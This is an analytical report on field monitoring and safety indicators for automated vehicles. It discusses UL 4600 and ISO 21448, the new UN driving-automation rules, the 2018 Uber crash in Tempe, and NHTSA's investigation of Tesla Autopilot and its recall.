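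If the pattern holds, the team reopens the hazard log entry, keeps the taxis off the road at dusk, and adds a separate claim about dusk with its own threshold. Developers then collect more dusk data, retrain the model, and restart the count from zero for the new version. If the pattern disappears and a new sample of a size fixed in advance falls below the threshold, the team can keep the claim, provided it records why. The team should not raise the threshold merely because the fleet has crossed it. Some methods mathematically update confidence in a claim with each new result, but the team still has to look for the cause.

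### Can indicators keep a safety case valid?

UL 4600 relies on a largely implicit argument that a manufacturer with enough good indicators will notice when its safety case stops being true and repair it in time. Ratiu and colleagues, three of whom work in the Volkswagen group, set out this argument as a tree of claims so that they could challenge it.

Their top claim is that SPIs, as part of the company's safety management, keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This claim depends on three others. The first is that the company has defined enough indicators. Lagging indicators must record every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle, and leading indicators must warn early enough for someone to react. The second is that staff collect violations reliably and find the root cause of each one in good time. They need to work faster when exposure is greater,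 because a large fleet will encounter the same fault again sooner than a small one.

The third claim is that the company responds adequately. It can revise the safety case and the indicators, change the software or training data, or restrict operation. Restrictions range from lower speeds and closed-off areas to grounding the whole fleet.

Ratiu and colleagues then list eleven challenges to these claims, including limits on what indicators can cover. In an open and changing environment, perhaps no set of indicators can detect every way in which a safety case becomes invalid. Safety cases are also so large that engineers can attach indicators to only some of the claims. There is also no guarantee that a leading indicator will leave enough time to find a cause and respond. The response may come too late or not work, and a restriction on operation may be too mild.

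They answer with what they call meta-SPIs, eight monitors that check whether the indicators are doing their job. These are five of them.

| Challenge | Sign that the challenge is correct | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The indicators leave gaps | A high-level claim fails while every indicator below it looks fine | Add lower-level indicators |
| Warnings come too late for the staff to handle | An indicator is crossed again before staff have analysed the previous crossing | Take immediate contingency action |
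| Nobody can find the cause | An investigation ends without a conclusive cause | Improve the diagnostics |
| The response does not work | The same violation recurs after the response | Treat the response as ineffective |
| The restrictions are too mild | Violations continue under the restrictions | Tighten them, or ground the fleet |

This reply is quite limited, because a monitor for gaps can react only after a high-level claim has failed, and one of the eight reacts only after an actual loss. Such a monitor is a lagging indicator of whether the leading indicators work, so it can stop a company from repeating a mistake but can't protect the first victim. The monitor for backlogs is more useful in practice because it can show, before anyone gets hurt, that the safety team is falling behind.

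The monitors also have the statistical problem of the six misses. If a repair brings the taxis' miss rate down to exactly the limit, the next month's count will still cross the threshold 37% of the time and make the repair look like a failure. A company with 100 such indicators, all running at half their limits, could expect about five false alarms a month, and its staff would have to investigate them all. Ratiu and colleagues do not suggest thresholds for the monitors or test them on a fleet. They describe the set as an incomplete starting point and plan to validate it.

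As a partial safeguard against unreliable leading indicators, UL 4600 highly recommends that manufacturers compare what the indicators predicted with the harm that later occurred, and recalibrate the indicators to match. Near misses, for example, are useful only if they correlate with collisions, and the comparison tests whether they do. This comparison takes longer for safer fleets because they have fewer collisions.

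### ISO 21448 and the hazards that are nobody's fault

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can occur without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. For example, a pedestrian detector can work as its developers designed it and still miss someone in poor light. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a bug, and is based on the assumption that a function is safe if it works as intended.

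According to ISO (2022), such a hazard arises when a *triggering condition* in the surroundings activates a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance, and the vehicle then behaves hazardously. In one of its examples, automatic emergency braking misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. In the invented taxi fleet, dusk would be the triggering condition and weak detection in low light would be the functional insufficiency.

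ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Before release, manufacturers try to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. They can't eliminate it, because they miss some triggering conditions and the assumptions behind the design may stop being true.

ISO added Clause 13 to ISO 21448 in the 2022 edition to address the period after a manufacturer activates the function for end users. The clause covers what to observe in the field, how to evaluate and resolve issues, and which documents to produce. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) note in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* that the monitoring process has to be in place before release. If a company decides what its cars should record only after the first incident, it may have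 no record of that incident.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) illustrates this monitoring with BMW's Personal Pilot L3. A vehicle that can't continue safely performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Frequent manoeuvres can themselves be a safety problem, so a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every one across the customer fleet. The manoeuvres serve as a leading indicator, though the framework doesn't use that term. The paper reports that every parameter for the BMW system is within its expected range, but gives no counts, distances or thresholds that would let a reader check this.

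ISO 21448 applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5, including those at which a human driver must supervise. It therefore covers a motorway assistant that relies on an attentive driver, which is mostly outside the scope of UL 4600. ISO 21448 also counts foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising, as a possible contributor to hazards.

ISO 21448 addresses insufficiencies of AI algorithms at the level of the vehicle and its functions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the AI component itself. It has separate clauses on training data and on measures during operation, so a finding from the road can change the requirements for the dataset as well as those for the car. Because a modified AI system needs new approval, developers who retrain the taxis' detector on dusk scenes have to show again that it meets its safety requirements, including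 those for daylight.

### The new UN rules

Standards like these are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations went further on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules have two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, because some countries approve each vehicle type before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

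Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News had expected this to take only about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

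UNECE's draft rules require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and a safety case. They must store safety-relevant data on the vehicle, monitor performance continuously after release and report on it. Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Poor monitoring therefore removes part of the basis for approving the vehicle.

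The rules are less definite about what must follow from a report. A guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for the forum's November 2026 session, helps manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules but creates no new obligations. In April the European Commission proposed guidance that linked incident monitoring to system updates and continuous improvement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the engineering association SAE wanted a performance issue to count as an unreasonable risk only when it was frequent and severe enough to justify that label. A manufacturer that followed SAE's wording might reasonably conclude that missing six pedestrians without a collision was not an unreasonable risk.

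By October the Commission was proposing amendments to the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists leading SPIs among them, as well as explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. Presumably the Commission thought the first version had not already dealt with these. In the same month Britain submitted a long list of drafting faults, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", undefined units, and report templates that classify damage in conflicting ways. Two manufacturers who interpret the definition differently will produce counts that nobody can compare.

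The Commission has also tested possible leading indicators on SHRP2, an American dataset of ordinary human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results, but crashes are so rare that most alarms from such an indicator would still come from ordinary driving.

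The results may also not carry over to automated vehicles. Koopman, Kane and Black warned in 2019 of a "human filter" in data from human drivers, who avoid many dangerous situations before they develop. If people habitually slow down for tight bends, their driving data will contain few signs that an automatic braking system works badly there. An automated vehicle might take the same bend faster and expose the weakness. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to other datasets and to field data.

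In an "end-to-end" system, a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the path. Japan has told the UN working group that accidents involving these systems are hard to reproduce and their root causes hard to find. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants broadly agreed that Regulation 185 can apply to such systems and shouldn't treat them as a special case. They also recognised that root-cause analysis is important. Japan wants to explore whether explainability methods, which show why a model acted as it did, could provide a basis for that analysis and for corrective action. Until there is such a basis, manufacturers may be able to report an incident fully without knowing what to change.

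Some narrower UN rules on monitoring already apply. The regulation on automated lane keeping requires manufacturers to monitor their fleets, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, has a section on monitoring and has been in force since September 2024.

Reports to a regulator do not by themselves show how safe a system is. American manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration under its Standing General Order. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that fleets driving more miles have more chances to crash, several reports may describe the same crash, and early reports may be incomplete. The order helps the agency spot incidents, but the counts can't be used to rank companies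 without a measure of exposure.

A British proposal, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, would tie reporting more closely to the safety case. Companies would tell the regulator immediately about any event that invalidates the safety case, and send other monitoring data periodically to show trends. An event could then be urgent even if it harmed nobody. This approach depends on companies making claims precise enough for someone to notice when one fails.

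### Why manufacturers struggle to comply

Software companies can release an update within days of spotting a problem. Nouri and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, studied what prevents the car industry from doing the same with automated driving. They interviewed eight people in the industry for about an hour each: two technical experts, a product owner, a product manager, and four people who worked on function development, verification, solution design or software processes. They combined the answers with a review of standards, regulations and research, and identified nine challenges.

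Before changing anything, engineers have to analyse which other parts of the vehicle and its safety documents the change could affect. If the definition of the function changes, they may also have to revise the hazard analysis, which takes weeks to months. Even a small adjustment to the speed range can require this revision. Because each change takes so much expert work, manufacturers are tempted to save up changes and analyse them together. This reduces the paperwork but delays each repair and the field data that would show whether the repair works.

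Repairs can also create new problems. A security fix may violate a safety requirement, so specialists in both fields have to check it. Developers must test that unchanged parts still work, which is especially hard when they have retrained a model. Some repairs need better sensors or processors than the cars have, so a software update isn't enough. After any repair, someone has to update the safety argument, which is often written in ordinary prose and supported by evidence scattered across different tools. If the change affects the vehicle's approval, national rules may require the manufacturer to get further permission before installing it.

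The study is small, and the researchers found participants through their professional network and at industry gatherings. They took notes instead of transcripts, though they checked the main statements with the participants afterwards. The results therefore can't show how common each problem is, and the estimate of weeks to months is based on practical experience, not measurement. But the account is plausible, and it exposes a mismatch with UL 4600. A leading indicator may give a few days' warning of a hazard that takes months to analyse and repair. Until the repair is ready, only restrictions on operation can protect people, so a manufacturer needs to have prepared and analysed them in advance.

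Koopman sees companies' attitude to defects as another obstacle. In his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022), he argues that carmakers have long maintained a "useful fiction" that a vehicle is safe for its whole life once it leaves the factory. Every defect is therefore an unwelcome surprise, and companies too often deny or play down the evidence to avoid blame and an expensive recall. He wants them to handle automatic incident reports routinely and correct most problems before they cause losses.

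Companies could use this approach as an excuse to release immature vehicles and let the public find the faults, a practice Koopman does not defend. In notes from the same year on how safety methods mature, he ranks "drive/crash/fix/drive" near the bottom and monitoring for the precursors of failure at the top. His approach differs from "drive/crash/fix/drive" only if the leading indicators work and the company acts on them. The Nimrod is a warning here too, because its crews and maintainers had also come to treat fuel leaks as routine.

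## Uber's road tests before the 2018 Tempe crash

A company that tests on public roads can collect field data before it has any customers. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had been collecting such data for at least 18 months when one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

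The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it also blamed ATG's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors.

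### The record before the crash

ATG gave investigators its records of 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. No test car hit a pedestrian in any of them. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Pedestrians vandalised stationary test cars twice. One test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a cycle lane, and another hit a parked car after its operator had steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

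Press accounts made this record sound worse. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2019) reported the count under a headline about autonomous Uber vehicles crashing 37 times, and quoted Reuters saying the cars may have failed to identify hazards in at least two crashes. The software may have missed the bollard, though the NTSB does not say so, and a human was steering the other car when it hit the parked one. The 25 rear-end crashes could have happened because test cars braked unexpectedly, but the NTSB doesn't describe how the cars were moving beforehand. It also gives no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate.

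Near misses should have been a richer source, since the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators used a tablet to tag unusual events and odd software behaviour. When they took control, they could also mark whether the situation had been hazardous. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that their duties included tagging near misses and that they met a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes after each shift. Neither report gives the number of tags, identifies who reviewed them or describes a design change that came from one.

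### Who was responsible for safety

ATG had more than 1,000 employees and a technical System Safety team, but no operational safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB, ATG instead relied on Uber's general company values to guide safety, including "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

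Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. It had installed the tablet to make recording easier, but the driver, who was responsible for preventing collisions, now had to look away from the road to report a near miss.

Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. ATG told investigators that it usually spot-checked them after a report of misconduct, and it couldn't document how often it did so. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its policy called for dismissing anyone who physically used a phone while operating a test car. Finding 18 violations with so few checks was a leading indicator that operators were an unreliable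 safeguard. Yet during the same period, ATG removed the second person from the cars.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at ATG had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. On her last drive, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but the NTSB does not report how she behaved on those earlier drives.

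### The last 5.6 seconds

ATG's software gave each detected object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". For most labels, it then assumed the object had a goal, such as following the lane, and predicted its path from that goal and its past positions. This timeline condenses the one in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
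|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
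| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and plan to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing its label for her and never labelled her a pedestrian. Such changes would also appear in the logs of ordinary drives, so developers could have searched those logs for objects whose labels kept changing. The NTSB does not report whether ATG did this or how common such objects were.

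Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's past positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the best evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Mislabelling is a familiar weakness of perception software, but engineers had chosen what should happen after a label changed, and a design review could have questioned that choice without road data. Replaying recorded drives could have shown how often discarding past positions made a prediction worse. ATG later replayed the crash data using software from September 2018. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the repair works for this crash, but weaker evidence that it works for other crossings, because ATG tested it on the case that had exposed the fault.

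The software did not assign a goal to jaywalking pedestrians. It could still predict their path from their speed, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Of the software's flaws, this is the one with the strongest evidence that Uber ATG already had the information it needed. ATG trained operators for jaywalkers on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves. But ATG did not make handling jaywalkers a requirement for the software. Crash statistics would not have revealed the hazard, because the ten-year record for the stretch of road where the crash happened showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries.

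**Delayed braking.** The software suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s³. ATG added this delay for fear that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. ATG could have learned from earlier tests how many suppressed alarms were real, provided it had logged them and checked each against the video. The NTSB gives no figures for false alarms or suppressed braking.

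Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that even if the car had braked immediately, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software's limits made braking build up so slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Predicting her path earlier would have made much more difference.

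ATG had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the car also avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

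With this system off, ATG relied mainly on the operator's training and attention, the kind of mitigation that MIL-STD-882E ranks lowest. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and get worse as failures become rarer. A long run of uneventful laps could have weakened the operator's attention.

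The NTSB notes that before the crash ATG had planned various technical and operational changes, but doesn't say which of the changes it later made were among them. If ATG had already planned to account for jaywalkers, test data may have reached the designers, and ATG's mistake was to keep driving at up to 45 mph while it waited for the fix. If it hadn't, the information probably never got past the operators and their trainers.

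### The warning of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing-operations group, emailed senior colleagues about the safety of the programme. The news site The Information published the email in December 2018. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the site confirmed the claims with current and former employees. Packt reports that the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, who headed the unit, as well as its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers.

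Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018) quotes Miller's email as saying that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) adds his claim that in February "a car was damaged nearly every other day". That would be about 14 cases that month, whereas the records ATG gave the NTSB average about two a month. The NTSB's list covers only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may also have counted manual driving and minor scrapes. The NTSB's final report does not mention the email, so it does not resolve the difference.

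His complaints about how ATG handled incidents matter more here than the count because, if he was right, the feedback loop failed at triage. He wrote that staff had not properly investigated a series of near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. Alphr's *Uber aware cars were "routinely in accidents" just days before fatal accident* reports his claim that reviews came days or weeks late, and describes a car driving along the pavement for several metres. According to Packt, he had also written a report on a near-crash in November 2017 and urged colleagues to investigate, but they ignored it.

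Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car. Five days later, on 18 March, the cars still had only one person. That was too little time to redesign the software, but ATG could have restricted testing immediately, as it did when it stopped all road tests the day after Herzberg died. Miller left Uber that month. Almost two years later, Uber Advanced Technologies Group (2020) told Congress that it remained "deeply regretful".

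Miller warned about how the company handled incidents, which is consistent with the NTSB's criticism of ATG's risk management. These accounts contain no evidence that he predicted the specific failure in Tempe.

### What Uber changed

ATG resumed road tests on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Engineers changed the frequency of ATG's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. ATG told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but tests at 25 mph can't show whether they would increase at 45 mph.

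A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. ATG set up a safety department separate from its development and testing teams, and any employee could now ask it to suspend tests over a safety concern. ATG's internal audit recommended consistently requiring software to pass offline and track tests before going on the road. According to the NTSB, another new team was meant to improve the link between testing and development.

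Kenner (2019) told other developers and officials in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* that ATG was still developing a safety case in June 2019. UL 4600 did not appear until two years after the crash.

### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB asked ATG to finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. It wanted the system to cover safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Of these, assurance is closest to the feedback loop because it means continually checking whether existing controls work and looking for new risks.

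ATG said in May 2019 that this would take four or five years. Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, took over the unit in early 2021. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed, but that doesn't show that Uber completed the work. Aurora says its own system includes a ban on retaliation against people who report concerns, a five-step process for following up each report, and an internal site where staff can see the report's status. If the system works as Aurora describes, a manager in Miller's position could at least have seen whether anyone had acted on his report.

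The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. At the time, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, but the NTSB was still calling for mandatory, evaluated safety information in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). It has since described the voluntary reports as having "a very limited benefit".

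Arizona had collected no safety information from developers before the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit applications that include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications before granting permits. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test there as ATG had. Pennsylvania had responded faster, issuing guidance in July 2018 that called for either a second person or enhanced driver training in tests above 25 mph. Officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. The scheme was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had obtained permits.

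## Tesla Autopilot and the crashes the maker did not see

Uber's test cars carried a paid operator who could report a near miss on a tablet. Tesla sells its cars to the public, so it relies heavily on data the cars send to learn of crashes. Its Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it steers within the lane and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas crashed into emergency vehicles, according to The Star's *Tesla Autopilot probe escalates with US regulator's data demands* (2024). When the agency closed the main investigation, EA22002, in April 2024, it explained why Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash.

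### How a crash reaches Tesla

A Tesla can send crash data to the company over the mobile network, but only if there is a signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Even then, Tesla largely receives the data only if the car has fired a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the part of the bonnet that protects pedestrians. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in the 2021 national data involved an airbag deployment. It also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed, and concluded that Tesla did not know about every crash, or even every severe one.

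The 18% figure suggests that a company relying on airbag signals would miss most ordinary crashes. But it covers all makes of car, so it isn't the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla detects. Pretensioners can fire without airbags, and Tesla also hears about crashes from customers, lawsuits and the press.

Most of the rival manufacturers that NHTSA questioned received less data automatically than Tesla did. They mainly waited for customers to file claims and then followed up. A manufacturer with good telemetry can therefore look worse than one with none, although NHTSA concluded that telemetry did not fully explain why Tesla's crash reports differed from its rivals'.

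### The 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators studied video, data logs and other records in depth for 446 of the crashes, dating from 2018 to August 2022. The other 510 came from crash reports that Tesla filed over the following year. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

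| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
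| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups. It set aside the other 489, partly because it had too little data to assess some of them (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. In a set of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so an engineer who used those checks as an indicator would not have detected the problem.

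NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and its steering function switched off when they overcame that resistance. Rival systems paused and then resumed automatically. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving.

The 956 crashes include only those that somebody noticed and reported, so they are not a representative sample. NHTSA could still find a defect because it didn't need a crash rate. Video of a driver failing to react to a lorry that had been visible for several seconds is good evidence about that crash, however many others went unreported, but it can't show whether Autopilot crashes more or less often than a human driver.

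### A hazard log built from airbag crashes

Suppose a carmaker's assistance system covers a billion miles in a year and has 1,000 police-recorded crashes. The company learns of a crash only when a firing airbag triggers a signal, and one in ten of these signals fails to arrive. Overall, airbags fire in 18% of police-recorded crashes; the other figures are invented.

| Cause | Crashes | With airbag deployment | Received by the company | Share of all crashes | Share of the company's records |
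|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver not watching; car hits something ahead | 300 | 140 | 126 | 30% | 78% |
| Driver cancels the steering by accident; car drifts into a barrier | 600 | 20 | 18 | 60% | 11% |
| Car slides off a wet road | 100 | 20 | 18 | 10% | 11% |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 162 | 100% | 100% |

The company's staff enter 162 crashes in the hazard log, or one every 6.2 million miles, when the true figure is one every million miles, so they rate the likelihood too low. Accidental cancellation causes most of the crashes, but in the log it looks no more common than wet roads. The engineers will probably work on inattention first, which is sensible if they care only about the worst crashes. But a car that drifts into a barrier at 30 mph could drift into a cyclist next time, and the log gives the engineers little reason to redesign the steering controls.

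The missing crashes also make repairs harder to verify. If a redesign halved accidental cancellations, it would prevent 300 crashes, but the company would see its count fall only from 18 to 9, which could easily happen by chance.

Suppose human drivers on the same roads also have 1,000 police-reported crashes per billion miles. The two are equally safe, but a company that compared its 162 crashes with the police figure would conclude that its system was six times as safe. Dividing 162 by 0.18 gives 900, which is closer to 1,000, but this correction works only if the system's crashes set off airbags as often as crashes in general do. A system whose drivers fail to brake may have more severe crashes than average. A better method is to compare airbag crashes with airbag crashes, on similar roads and in cars of similar age, and to check how many signals went missing.

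NHTSA notes that Tesla typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators accuse the company of comparing these counts with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Their complaint concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable assistance system, which also needs constant supervision. The senators draw on a Reuters investigation and are pressing for stricter rules, but their objection is sound if they have described the comparison correctly. They also acknowledge that Tesla's safety report warns that poor connectivity and damaged equipment may prevent the company from capturing some events.

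NHTSA's counts may show a similar effect. Frontal collisions made up 57% of the relevant crashes in the first set but 31% in the second, which came entirely from mandatory reports. The change in reporting may explain some of this shift, although Tesla also changed its software over those years and the investigators had less data on the later crashes.

### Recall 23V838 and the query into it

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered about two million cars. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla made clear in the filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings but would add more warnings and alerts.

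The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver realises what has happened.
- Autopilot became stricter about attention when the car approached traffic lights and other controls away from motorways.
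- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the alerts became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

Most of these are warnings or checks on the driver. MIL-STD-882E would rank them below a change that removed the hazard, such as preventing drivers from using Autopilot on roads it can't handle.

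NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day to check whether the remedy had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) gives several reasons for the query. Cars with the update had already had 20 crashes of the types in EA22002, though NHTSA's summary lists no injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of traction and five involved an accidental override. NHTSA's engineers also ran preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, and could not find any difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the update. NHTSA has since opened another recall query over Waymo's school-bus recall, as CBT News reported in November 2026.

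Tesla had told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to the single-pull setting, the part of the remedy aimed most directly at accidental overrides, and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's testers found they could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after release. It had issued separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these weren't part of the recall. A recall requires a manufacturer to describe the defect and report how many cars it has repaired, so a fix released separately leaves less public information.

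The 20 crashes after the recall don't show whether the remedy worked. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same types in roughly a year before the recall, or about 17 a month, while the 20 later ones came in a little over four months, or fewer than five a month. The apparent improvement is unreliable because not every car received the update at once, the count was preliminary, and some reports may still have been on their way. To get the missing exposure data, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent.

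Tesla did not immediately comment on the request, according to The Star. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, but that figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. RQ24009 appears to have still been open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, with no published decision on the remedy.

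### What the Standing General Order adds

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system was active within 30 seconds before impact. The duty begins when the manufacturer has "notice" of the crash. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Tesla may therefore have to report a crash that its telemetry didn't record.

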